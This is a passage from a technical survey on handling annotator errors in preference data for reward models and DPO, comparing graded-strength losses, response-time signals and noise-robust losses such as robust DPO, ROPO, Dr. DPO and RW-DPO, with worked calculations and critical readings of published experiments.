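Wang and colleagues tested what happens when outliers stay in the data, though they did not inject errors. They normally kept only the three closest annotations for each pair, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Keeping those pairs lowered the score of their combined model from 93.7 to 92.7, and using all the annotations lowered it further to 92.3. The same filter would work on ratings. If four annotators give D scores of 1, 1, 1 and 10, the average is 3.25, but the three closest scores average 1. Like a Huber loss, this filter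 protects against an isolated slip but fails when several annotators make the same mistake.

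## Graded comparisons: when annotators also say how much better

In a graded comparison, an annotator judges which response is better and by how much, and can get either judgment wrong. Someone who slightly prefers A may record "B is much better", or may correctly pick A but overstate how much better it is. The harm from either mistake depends heavily on how the training loss uses the strength of the label.

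### Four ways to train on strength

*Beyond Binary Preferences* describes three simple changes to the Bradley-Terry loss and proposes ordinal regression as an alternative. Let $d$ be the recorded winner's current score minus the recorded loser's, and let $k$ be the recorded preference strength.

- A required margin subtracts a fixed amount from $d$, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(d-\mu_k)$ and the winner has to lead by more when the label is stronger. For Llama 2, Meta tried values of $\mu_k$ of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better".
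- A multiplied loss, $-w_k\log\sigma(d)$, counts stronger labels more, with weights such as 3, 2 and 1. HelpSteer2-Preference used this version.
- A soft label treats the strength as a probability $p_k$ that the recorded winner is better. The loss is $-p_k\log\sigma(d)-(1-p_k)\log\sigma(-d)$, with values such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. (Label smoothing is the same formula with one $p$ for every comparison.)
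- Ordinal regression divides the number line into intervals, one for each possible label. If $m$ is A's score minus B's, and $\zeta_{\text{low}}$ and $\zeta_{\text{high}}$ are the ends of a label's interval, the loss is $-\log\big[\sigma(\zeta_{\text{high}}-m)-\sigma(\zeta_{\text{low}}-m)\big]$.

Developers have to choose $\mu_k$, $w_k$ and $p_k$ by hand, while ordinal regression learns its thresholds together with the scores, in effect estimating what annotators mean by "much better". It also needs a penalty on large thresholds. Without one, if the scores already put every training comparison in the right interval, the model could keep lowering the loss by scaling up scores and thresholds together.

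All four losses also work in DPO, with $\hat r$ as the score.

### A label in the wrong direction

Suppose A leads B by 1, and the annotator records the right strength but the wrong winner. The table shows how strongly this label pulls A down, and its error influence compared with a label of the same strength that favors A. B's entries are equal and opposite.

| Loss (weakest and strongest setting) | Pull, weakest label | Influence, weakest label | Pull, strongest label | Influence, strongest label |
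|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Required margin (0 and 3) | 0.73 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.86 |
| Multiplied loss (1 and 3) | 0.73 | 1 | 2.19 | 3 |
| Soft label (0.65 and 0.95) | 0.38 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.9 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.79 |

(The last row assumes thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5.)

Multiplying a comparison's loss by 3 triples the influence of a wrong label, meaning the difference between its gradient and the one the correct label would have given. Requiring a margin of 3 raises the size of the wrong label's gradient only from 0.73 to 0.98 when the model scores the better response 1 point higher, because the logistic function can't exceed 1. The error's influence still nearly doubles, since the correct label's gradient, which points the other way, would also have been larger. Soft labels reduce the influence to $2p_k-1$ whatever the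 current scores are, where $p_k$ is the target probability for grade $k$.

But soft labels dampen correct labels too, so a fairer test is how far one mistake moves the fitted scores. Suppose 100 annotators compare A and B using only the weakest label, and 73 favor A. If one of those 73 mistakenly records the strongest label for B instead, A's fitted lead shrinks by 5% under plain Bradley-Terry, 6% with a required margin or ordinal regression (holding the thresholds fixed), 9% with soft labels and 12% with a multiplied loss. By this test, soft labels look worse than a required margin, because the strongest label (0.95) has three times the influence of the weakest (0.65).

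Giving strong labels more influence can still make sense, because annotators seem to get them wrong less often. The repeat judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implied flip rates of roughly 15% for "much better" and 29% for "slightly better". If a dataset contains equal numbers of each, 22% of its labels are flips. If "much better" labels get a weight of 3 and "slightly better" labels a weight of 1, flips make up 18.5% of the total weight. The same estimates suggest soft labels of about 0.85 and 0.71, so 0.95 would be overconfident.

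Like a wrong rating, a wrong soft label has a finite target. A network that memorizes a wrong label of 0.95 stops widening B's lead over A once it reaches 2.9. With a required margin of 3, the wrong label still pushes the scores apart with strength 0.5 when B's lead reaches 3, and it never stops pushing.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* proposes a variant of soft labels for DPO, $-\log\sigma\big((2p_k-1)\,d\big)$. A wrong label has the same error influence as before, $2p_k-1$, but a correct label has a different effect. An ordinary soft label of 0.65 has a target margin of 0.62, so a correct label for A would shrink A's true lead of 1. The variant widens the lead instead, though only weakly. In the paper's experiments, it outperformed ordinary soft labels, especially when most labels were only moderately confident. The experiments also used a larger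 $\beta$ than in DPO, which restores some of the effect of weak labels, whether right or wrong.

The noise may also depend on the prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, subtract a required margin and then divide the result by a learned noise scale $q(x)$ between 0.5 and 2:

$$\ell = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{d-\mu_k}{q(x)}\right).$$

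In the running example, a wrong label with a required margin of 3 pulls with strength 0.98 when $q=1$, 0.44 when $q=2$ and 2.00 when $q=0.5$. The method therefore dampens errors on prompts it treats as noisy and amplifies them on the others. It estimates $q$ from the predictions of five auxiliary models, and for each prompt it uses a model that was not trained on that prompt. Khorasani and colleagues caution that $q$ may reflect the auxiliary models' mistakes as well as annotator uncertainty.

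A version that also adjusts for response length beat DPO in 68.0% and 65.3% of comparisons on two sets of HelpSteer3 prompts, with a reward model as the judge. The experiments didn't include injected errors, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from handling noise.

### The right direction with the wrong strength

Plain Bradley-Terry doesn't use preference strength, so an annotator who picks the right response but misjudges how much better it is does no harm. Under any loss that uses strength, this mistake can affect the scores. The table shows the error's influence on A when an annotator gives A the strongest label over B instead of the weakest, and the weakest label over D instead of the strongest. A negative number means the error raises A's score.

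| Loss | A's lead over B overstated | A's lead over D understated |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0 | 0 |
| Required margin | −0.61 | +0.45 |
| Multiplied loss | −0.54 | +0.09 |
| Soft label | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| Ordinal regression | −0.82 | +1.12 |

Ordinal regression is the most sensitive to errors in strength because it penalizes a lead that is too large as well as one that is too small. If the label is "slightly better", a lead of 3 is as wrong as a lead of −1. With a required margin or a multiplied loss, a label for the right response always widens its lead, however weak the label. Errors in strength should still partly cancel if about as many annotators overstate as understate.

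*Beyond Binary Preferences* tests this by corrupting the labels in HelpSteer2, which run from −3 to 3, and training a Llama-3.1-8B reward model with ordinal regression. One kind of corruption moves a label one level up or down at random. The other replaces it with a random level. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, another standard test of reward models:

| Labels corrupted | Shifted, RewardBench | Shifted, RM-Bench | Random, RewardBench | Random, RM-Bench |
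|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 67.3% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 66.9% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 65.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 64.7% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

One-level shifts did almost no harm, even when they affected every label. This is reassuring about misjudged strength, but it doesn't show how much harm flips do, because a one-level shift can at most turn "slightly better" into a tie, not reverse the preference. Half of the shifts to the strongest labels also change nothing, because those labels are already at the end of the scale.

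The paper attributes this result to the learned thresholds absorbing systematic bias. But these shifts go up and down equally often, so there is little bias to absorb, and simple averaging may explain the result. Having every annotator overstate by one level would test the thresholds better.

Random replacement reverses some preferences, since three of the seven levels favor the wrong response. With 75% of labels replaced, about 32% are reversed and another 11% become ties, yet the model still scored 72.2% on RewardBench. The paper describes the result with 25% of labels replaced as competitive with clean training. Its RewardBench score was 3.9 points lower than with clean training, but shifting 75% of labels lowered the score by 3.5 points and shifting all of them did not lower it, so differences of this size may just be variation between training runs.

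The experiment corrupted labels only for ordinal regression, so it can't show whether the other three losses would have done worse. Without corruption, ordinal regression with symmetric thresholds had the highest average in seven of twelve combinations of dataset, language model and test. A required margin, a multiplied loss or soft labels beat it in several of the other five.

The paper also reports that ordinal regression made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for plain Bradley-Terry, and that the average margin of those errors fell from 3.83 to 0.50. Some of the drop in margin may reflect smaller scores overall, because the penalty on thresholds also limits their scale.

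Strength labels seem easy to memorize. After training on HelpSteer2, the model predicted the exact level for 60.2% of training pairs but only 29.7% of test pairs. It was within one level on 72.5% of the test pairs.

### Why finer labels can reduce statistical error

Even without mistakes, a two-way choice is a noisy measurement. If 80% of people prefer response 1 and each choice is recorded as 1 or 0, the labels have an average of 0.8 and a variance of 0.16. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, point out that finer labels can have the same average and less variance. With a tie option worth 0.5, for example, 60% of annotators could choose response 1 and 40% could choose a tie, which keeps the average at 0.8 but lowers the variance to 0.06. If the scale had an option worth 0.8, everyone could choose it and the variance would be zero.

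They train on these numbers with the soft-label loss. Its expected value is the same for every scale with the right average, so the choice of scale wouldn't matter with unlimited data. For limited data, they prove that graded labels give a Rademacher complexity no higher than that of two-way choices. Rademacher complexity measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise, and a lower value gives a tighter bound on the gap between training and test error.

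The proof depends on one assumption about annotators, which Liu and colleagues call the wisdom of the crowd. Individual annotators can be far off, but the average label for every pair must equal the share of the population that prefers response 1. Liu and colleagues compare this to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198.

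Flips violate this assumption. At a 10% flip rate, the average label in the example drops from 0.80 to 0.74, whether the scale has two levels or twenty. Finer grades reduce the scatter around the wrong average but don't correct the average itself. The assumption also fails if the loss assigns 0.75 to "slightly better" but annotators use that label for pairs on which 90% of people would agree. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators what the labels mean, for example that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer this response. That would help with consistency, but annotators would have to estimate other people's preferences instead of giving their own.

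Their experiments satisfied the assumption by construction, because a reward model with 27 billion parameters generated the labels. They trained two smaller reward models and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

| Labels | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

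Most of the gain came from allowing ties, and going from three levels to five added little. On held-out pairs from the training distribution, accuracy rose by less than one point even with exact probabilities. These results are for ideal annotators, so they are probably an upper limit on what grading can achieve with people who make mistakes.

### Inferring strength from response times and agreement

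Asking annotators how strong their preference is takes effort, and they may not report it consistently. An alternative is to infer strength from other information, such as how quickly they answered, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) combines choices and response times in one loss, based on a psychological model of how people reach decisions. When a preference is strong, nearly everyone chooses the same response, so the choices provide little information about its strength, but response times still do. For linear reward models, the variance of the usual estimate grows exponentially with the size of the true parameters, while the new estimate's variance grows only linearly. Errors in estimating response times have only a second-order effect on the new estimate, so small errors barely change it. This protection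 doesn't extend to misclicks, which corrupt the choice itself.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) makes weaker assumptions about timing. It groups comparisons, for instance by annotator, and ranks those in each group from fastest to slowest. It fits this ranking with a Plackett-Luce model that uses the margins as scores, and adds an artificial last item with a score of 0 to push every margin above zero. A group with only one comparison gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

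Grouping lets an error spread from one comparison to another. Suppose an annotator should quickly choose A over D and then, more slowly, A over B, but misclicks on B in the second comparison, faster than in the first. The method treats this as a strong preference for B. The error influence on the A–B margin is 1.14, close to that of an ordinary flip. But the influence on the A–D margin is 1.04, although the annotator judged that pair correctly. Careless clicks are often fast, so using response time could make mistaken labels look like strong preferences.

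In simulations with noisy response times, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's accuracy with 61–83% of the data. Shuffling the times removed the advantage, which confirms that the times were informative. On MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, response time didn't help, possibly because annotators also had to record preference strengths and reasons while being timed. Using the annotators' stated preference strength raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four annotators of each pair raised it by 3.0 points.

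Agreement therefore seems to be the most reliable of these signals, but it requires several labels per pair. Random strengths also beat Bradley-Terry on MultiPref's test set when both were trained for three epochs. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to the ranking loss reducing overfitting. The benefit did not carry over to RewardBench 2.

Reward models can also supply preference strengths. *APLOT* (2025) estimates a margin for each pair during training, and reports higher accuracy than plain Bradley-Terry when the data has 20% label noise.

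### Comparing one preference with another

Annotators can also say which of two preferences is stronger, without using a scale. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* turns such a judgment into a required margin. If the preference for A over D is stronger than the preference for A over B, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log\sigma\big(m_{AD} - m_{AB}\big),$$

where training treats $m_{AB}$ as a fixed number and limits it to between 0 and 10. The researchers tested the method with DPO on UltraFeedback, using score differences to decide which preference was stronger. When they paired preferences at random, the trained model beat plain DPO 62.4% of the time, with a reward model as the judge. Using the true score differences as required margins won 61.3%, and using them to multiply the loss won 53.7%.

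A wrong strength rating does limited damage here. In the running example, the correct label widens A's lead over D with strength 0.12, while the wrong label widens A's lead over B with strength 0.88. That is too strong for a close pair, but A still ends up ahead of B.

When the researchers flipped 10%, 30% or 50% of these strength labels at random, win rates fell as the noise increased. When they instead used a temperature setting to flip mostly close calls, results stayed level or improved slightly. With random pairing, the win rate was 56% at a temperature of 1 and 59% at 16, and accuracy rose from 67.2% to 69.5%. They conclude that the method is robust to annotator noise and suggest that the noise reduces overfitting.

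This conclusion is too generous. Even the lowest temperature adds noise, and the win rate there was about 6 points below the 62.4% with clean labels. At a temperature of 16, a two-point difference in strength gives the correct label only 53% of the time, so the labels are close to random. If the model still beats plain DPO 59% of the time, much of that gain can't come from knowing which preference is stronger. Requiring some margin may be enough to help, since a fixed margin of 1 for every pair won 54.9%. Neither test reversed the underlying preferences, so neither measures robustness to annotators choosing the wrong response. Both measure only robustness to errors in preference strength.

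## Training losses that correct, cap or relabel wrong comparisons

A developer who suspects that some comparisons are wrong, but doesn't know which, can change the loss instead of the labels. Most losses proposed for this are versions of DPO. They use only the margin between two responses, so they also work for reward models.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Suppose the developer knows the flip rate $\varepsilon$ and nothing else. Let $d$ be the recorded winner's current score minus the recorded loser's. Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in a 2023 technical note, applies label smoothing, treating every label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$:

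$$\ell_{\text{cons}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-d).$$

Robust DPO, from Chowdhury and colleagues, reverses the sign of the second term and rescales the result:

$$\ell_{\text{rob}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-d)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

This makes the loss unbiased. If each label flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the average of $\ell_{\text{rob}}$ over flipping and not flipping is exactly the plain DPO loss on the original label. With enough data, training on labels with these random flips leads to the same scores as training on clean ones.

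A label pulls the recorded winner up with strength $\sigma(-d)$ under plain DPO. As *When Human Preferences Flip* shows, conservative DPO lowers this to $\sigma(-d)-\varepsilon$ and robust DPO raises it to $\sigma(-d)+\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The error influence of one flip adds up the wrong pull and the lost correct one, so it changes by twice these amounts, from 1 to $1-2\varepsilon$ under conservative DPO and to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ under robust DPO. At a flip rate of 20%, the running example looks like this:

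| | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error influence of one flip | 1 | 0.6 | 1.67 |
| Fitted lead of A over B (true value 1) | 0.57 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Fitted lead of A over D (true value 3) | 1.22 | 0.68 | 3.00 |
| Change in A's lead over D from one more flip in 100 comparisons | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

Conservative DPO reduces the influence of a flip only because it weakens every label, including the correct ones. Flips shrink each recorded win rate's distance from one half by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$, and smoothing applies the same factor again. Smoothing helps prevent overconfidence but worsens the bias from flips.

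Robust DPO removes that bias but increases variance. One extra flip in 100 comparisons changes A's lead over D by 12% of its fitted value, compared with 5% under plain DPO. The fitted lead is infinite if A wins 80 or more of the 100 recorded comparisons, which happens more than a quarter of the time. The loss also has no lower limit. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the pull never drops below 0.33, so a network that memorizes a flipped label keeps widening the wrong lead, whereas under conservative DPO it would stop at a lead of 1.39.

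A wrong guess of $\varepsilon$ also does more damage under robust DPO. If the true flip rate is 20% and the developer assumes 10%, robust DPO corrects only part of the shrinkage and fits A's leads over B and D as 0.72 and 1.65. If the developer assumes 30%, A's lead over B is 1.71 and its lead over D has no finite value. Conservative DPO fits leads that are too small whatever the guess, but it ranks the responses correctly for any guess below 50%. *ROPO* criticizes robust DPO because it is exact only when the guess is exact. It criticizes conservative DPO because flips leave it unaffected only at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where its loss is the same for both labels and the model learns no preferences.

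Luo and colleagues tested both losses, supplying the true flip rate. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, with 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels flipped. A reward model then compared the results with those of plain DPO trained on the unflipped labels. Averaged over the three flip rates, robust DPO won 45.3% of the time, plain DPO 40.7% and conservative DPO 36.8%, which is the order the calculation suggests.

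Other experiments gave conflicting results. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, conservative DPO had a higher win rate than plain DPO on UltraFeedback at every flip rate from 10% to 40%, and robust DPO had a lower one. The flips depended on the content of the pair, which violated both methods' assumption of a constant flip rate. *ROPO* reports very poor results for conservative DPO, such as a 58.9% win rate at 40% flips, compared with 82.7% for plain DPO. However, the paper prints the smoothed loss with $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ swapped. If the code contained the same error, it trained the model to prefer the losing responses.

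### Giving less weight to labels the model contradicts

Developers rarely know the flip rate of a real dataset. Several losses avoid the problem by using the model's own scores to decide which labels to distrust. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose Dr. DPO, which replaces the average of the log-probabilities with the logarithm of an average:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\beta'\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\sigma(d)^{1/\beta'}\big].$$

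This method multiplies each comparison's gradient by a weight proportional to $\sigma(d)^{1/\beta'}$, so a label counts for less if the model gives it a low probability. Suppose a batch contains two comparisons, and the model gives the recorded labels probabilities of 90% and 37%. At the default $\beta'=1$, their weights are 1.42 and 0.58. At $\beta'=0.1$, they are almost 2 and 0.

Wu and colleagues derive the loss from distributionally robust optimization, which normally prepares a model for the least favorable version of its data. Their formula instead uses the reweighting of the data under which the recorded labels look most probable. This protects the loss against flipped labels, whereas a true worst case would put more weight on labels that contradict the model's predictions.

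*ROPO* keeps the DPO loss but adds a second term that stays bounded however strongly the model contradicts the label:

$$\ell = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\Big[-\log\sigma(d) + \alpha\,\sigma(-d)\Big].$$

The experiments use $\alpha=14$, which makes the second term dominate. (With two responses, this term is the same as the Mallows-based loss for best-of-N choices.) For A and D, with a margin of 3, the pulls are:

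| Loss | Pull of the correct label | Pull of the flipped label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 |
| *ROPO*, $\alpha = 14$ | 0.17 | 0.39 | 2.3 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 1$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

(Dr. DPO also multiplies both of its pulls by a factor that is the same for the whole batch.)

*ROPO* also filters the data. After a round of training, it drops the 20% of comparisons with the highest loss and trains again on the rest. To avoid losing the dropped prompts, it has the model write three new responses to each, pairs the original responses as winners with the new ones as losers, and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the training data.

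On HH-RLHF, Dr. DPO's accuracy on held-out comparisons was 66.2% with no labels deliberately flipped and 58.8% with 40% flipped, compared with 63.6% and 55.2% for plain DPO. Dr. DPO therefore led by 2.6 points before any labels were flipped, and its lead grew to only 3.6 points. Wu and colleagues take the initial lead as a sign that HH-RLHF already contains wrong labels. That is plausible, but a loss that helps for some unrelated reason would produce the same lead.

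With 40% of labels flipped, plain DPO's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses fell from 54.4% to 49.0%, but Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. The rise is surprising because wrong labels shouldn't improve a model. Either chance can move these win rates by about 5 points or the flips had some useful side effect, such as less overfitting.

*ROPO* reports a large advantage on summaries of online posts. With Mistral-7B, its win rate fell from 79.0% to 75.8% at 40% flips, while that of plain DPO fell from 63.0% to 49.6%. But it was already 16 points ahead without added flips, and it uses extra training data that plain DPO doesn't get. A test on UltraFeedback separates the components:

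| Method, Mistral-7B | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| New loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| New loss and filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| New loss, filtering and new responses | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

The paper calls filtering the most effective part of the method, but with 40% of the labels flipped, the new loss added 3.7 points and filtering added only 1.7. The new responses helped on the original data but slightly hurt at the 40% flip rate. Without added flips, the new loss did worse than plain DPO.

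### Correct labels that look wrong

Dr. DPO and ROPO down-weight a label when the model's scores contradict it. At a 10% flip rate, most such labels on a close pair like A and B correctly record that the annotator preferred the lower-scoring response, so these losses also down-weight correct labels.

The fitted margins then become too large. If annotators compare A and B many times without any flips, plain DPO fits the true lead of 1, whereas *ROPO*'s loss fits 3.25. Even with 20% flips, *ROPO*'s loss fits 2.46. Dr. DPO doubles every margin at $\beta'=2$. At its default setting, it fits no finite lead, because it keeps widening A's lead as long as A wins more than half the comparisons. *ROPO* similarly proves that the optimum of its bounded term gives the more popular response a preference probability of 100%.

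Models trained with these losses learn which response the majority prefers, but not how large the majority is. That is harmless if a developer only needs the order of the responses, but harder to defend when annotators disagree because their tastes differ, since the loss treats the minority's sincere choices as errors. *ROPO* keeps a small share of the DPO loss partly to help prevent discrimination against minorities.

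Filtering also drops comparisons that still have their original label. In a test on the summarization data, 60% of the comparisons that *ROPO* dropped were injected flips, compared with 34% when the filter used the plain DPO loss.

### Using the annotators' uncertainty

DPO-PRO adjusts the loss on each pair according to how divided the annotators are, rather than the model's own estimate of whether the label is right. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a soft label $q$, such as the share of annotators who prefer the first response. They assume the true share could lie anywhere within $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ of $q$, where $\rho$ sets the strength of the correction, and train on the value in that range that gives the highest loss.

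This range is widest when the annotators are evenly split. With $\rho=0.1$, a soft label of 0.73 for A over B falls to 0.59, while one of 0.95 for A over D falls only to 0.89. The loss discourages confidence mainly on close pairs, even when their soft labels are exactly right.

With one annotator per pair, $q$ is 0 or 1 and the range has no width, so DPO-PRO is identical to plain DPO and a single misclick has its full effect. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels first, but then every pair gets the same correction, whether its label is doubtful or solid.

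They tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback with soft labels from a reward model. Their "noise" didn't flip individual labels. It mixed each soft label with its opposite, so that at 30% a label of 0.95 became 0.68. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the win rates against the dataset's chosen responses were:

| Method | No noise | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
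| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.008$ | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

At 30% noise, even the lightest version of DPO-PRO (27.8%) scored below plain DPO (28.2%) and Dr. DPO (29.1%). These figures, from the paper itself, contradict its statement that DPO-PRO leads at every noise level when a reward model is used as the judge.

DPO-PRO leads at 60% label noise, but at that level the average label favors the worse response. A 0.95 probability of preferring the better response becomes 0.41. This gives an advantage to any method that learns less from its labels, whether or not it can recognize errors.

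In a second experiment, on designing reward functions for a public health program, DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35.3% without noise to 63.9% with 30% noise, while plain DPO's fell from 55.0% to 45.0%. Robustness can't explain a gain of almost 29 points from worse labels, so these results probably depend heavily on chance.

### Estimating which labels are wrong

A more ambitious approach is to estimate the chance that each particular label is a flip and to reverse the likeliest ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* does this with flipping-aware DPO. Its loss is

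$$\ell = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(d) + \varepsilon_x\,\sigma(-d)\big],$$

where $\varepsilon_x$ is a separate flip probability for each comparison. A logistic regression predicts it from the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the model and their scores. Training alternates between this regression and the language model. When $\varepsilon_x$ exceeds one half, the gradient changes direction and the label counts in reverse.

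If the flip probabilities are right, this loss recovers the true scores, as robust DPO does, but a single flip has less influence than it does under robust DPO. With $\varepsilon_x=0.2$ for every pair, the influence is 0.51 on A and B and 0.15 on A and D. The loss discounts surprising labels without exaggerating margins because it assumes a specific flip rate and also allows for ordinary upsets.

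With 40% of labels flipped on a cleaned version of HH-RLHF, flipping-aware DPO had an accuracy of 98.8%, compared with 62.0% for the next-best method. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 70.8% and 54.1%. Much of this advantage comes from how the researchers created the flips. They flipped every pair to which a random logistic model gave a high enough flip probability, so the errors followed a fixed rule of the kind the method fits. The experiment does show how much a developer could gain by knowing what causes the errors. On UltraFeedback without added flips, where the causes were unknown, the method's win rate was 66.9%, compared with 67.0% for plain DPO.

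The method also needs a model that is already fairly good. The proof that the regression finds the right flip probabilities assumes that the model's preferences are correct. When the researchers skipped a warm-up phase for the regression, accuracy with 20% of comparisons flipped dropped from 97–99% to 77–85%.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the margin alone to weigh whether each label is correct, flipped, or attached to a pair with no clear winner. It standardizes the margin by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. A high value counts as evidence for a correct label, a low value for a flip, and a value near zero for a tie. The loss is a mixture of the ordinary DPO loss, the DPO loss for the reversed label, and a penalty on large margins in either direction. Training starts with plain DPO and phases in the correction, applying it more strongly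 to comparisons where one possibility dominates.

Because the method subtracts the average margin, it can count a label as evidence of a flip even when the model supports that label, as happens when the label's margin is 1 and the average is 2. This may be why the method gives the "flipped" state so much weight. In a test that corrupted difficult pairs, that state received 26.5% of the total weight at a corruption rate of 5%, and 47.0% at 30%. Cho and colleagues warn that these weights guide training and are not an audit of the data.

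In the main test of flipped labels, a reward model judged each trained model against plain DPO trained on clean labels. PLC-DPO's win rate was 66.9% with 5% of training labels flipped and 61.9% with 30% flipped. The win rates were 55.6% and 56.9% for *ROPO*'s method, and 51.3% and 33.8% for Dr. DPO. The test set, Vicuna, has only 80 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

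Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test set, PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 60.5% against plain DPO trained on the same data, and the next-best method averaged 55.5%. PLC-DPO lost to plain DPO in some combinations, and its lowest win rate was 41.2%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced the reward model as judge on 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, PLC-DPO's lead over *ROPO*'s method almost disappeared (56.8% against 56.5%).

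### RW-DPO, step by step

Luo and colleagues give each comparison a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1, their estimate of the probability that the label reports the true preference. A weight of 1 gives plain DPO, 0.5 makes the comparison irrelevant and 0 reverses the label. One weight per label would be enough to explain away any dataset, so the method charges a penalty for every weight below 1. It proceeds as follows:

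1. Train the language model with plain DPO and set every weight to 1.
2. Compute $d$ for every comparison and divide it by a robust estimate of the standard deviation, based on the median so that a few extreme values don't distort it. Call the result $z$. The method doesn't subtract the average, so a negative $z$ always means that the model contradicts the label.
3. Convert $z$ to an agreement $u=\tanh(z/2)$, which lies between −1 and 1.
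4. If $u\ge 0$, set the weight to 1. If $u<0$, set it to
$$w = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{\varpi\,(1-u)}{2\,|u|\,(1+\varpi)}\right\},$$
where $\varpi$ is the current price of lowering the weight further.
5. Train the language model for some more steps with the loss $-\log\big[w\,\sigma(d)+(1-w)\,\sigma(-d)\big]$.
6. Return to step 2. The price $\varpi$ falls as a weight falls, and it reaches zero at a chosen threshold. A comparison that gets this far drops to a weight of 0, which reverses its label.

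The outcome depends on the value of $z$ at which the penalty starts to weaken and on the threshold for reversing a label. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 and a flipped label puts D above A, so that $z=-3$. With the settings Luo and colleagues used to recover flips in simulations, and with the scores held fixed, the weight falls to 0.67, 0.56, 0.50, 0.44, 0.37 and 0.24 on successive passes, and then to 0. With the more cautious settings they used for language models, it falls to 0.60 and levels off at 0.57. The label then has little effect, but the method never reverses it. A label that puts B above A, with $z=-1$, keeps a weight of 0.90 under the cautious settings.

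In simulations where scores were a linear function of known features, RW-DPO reduced the relative error of the estimated parameters from 0.632 under plain DPO to 0.381, averaged over random flip rates from 10% to 40%. Nearly all of this improvement came from correcting the size of the margins. The error in the parameters' direction, which determines how the model orders responses, barely changed (from 0.383 to 0.378). This fits the theory that random flips shrink margins without systematically changing their order. When flips occurred only on clear pairs, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones, and the error in direction fell from 0.150 to 0.092.

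Flips were much harder to find in language-model training. RW-DPO flagged 30–31% of them, together with 11–13% of the correct labels, so at most half of its flags were right. The win rates against plain DPO trained on unflipped labels were nevertheless good:

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Robust DPO, true rate known | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
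| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Luo and colleagues also measured where the corrections went. At 10%, 20% and 30% flips, RW-DPO applied 26%, 43% and 51% of its total correction to flipped labels. PLC-DPO applied 10%, 20% and 30%, exactly what it would have achieved by correcting labels at random. (Cho and colleagues found better than random detection in their own tests, where a flipped pair had a higher "flipped" weight than an unflipped one about 73% of the time.)

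The two methods had the same average win rate, although only one found flipped labels, so finding flips can't be the main reason for their success in this experiment. Both also beat plain DPO without added flips. They may mainly limit overfitting, since Luo and colleagues trained for two epochs and both methods reduce the influence of labels that the model has trouble fitting. The reward model that judged the outputs could also have scored them higher for some feature unrelated to the labels. On held-out comparisons with clean labels, both methods were slightly less accurate than plain DPO.

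### Why no method can recover every flip

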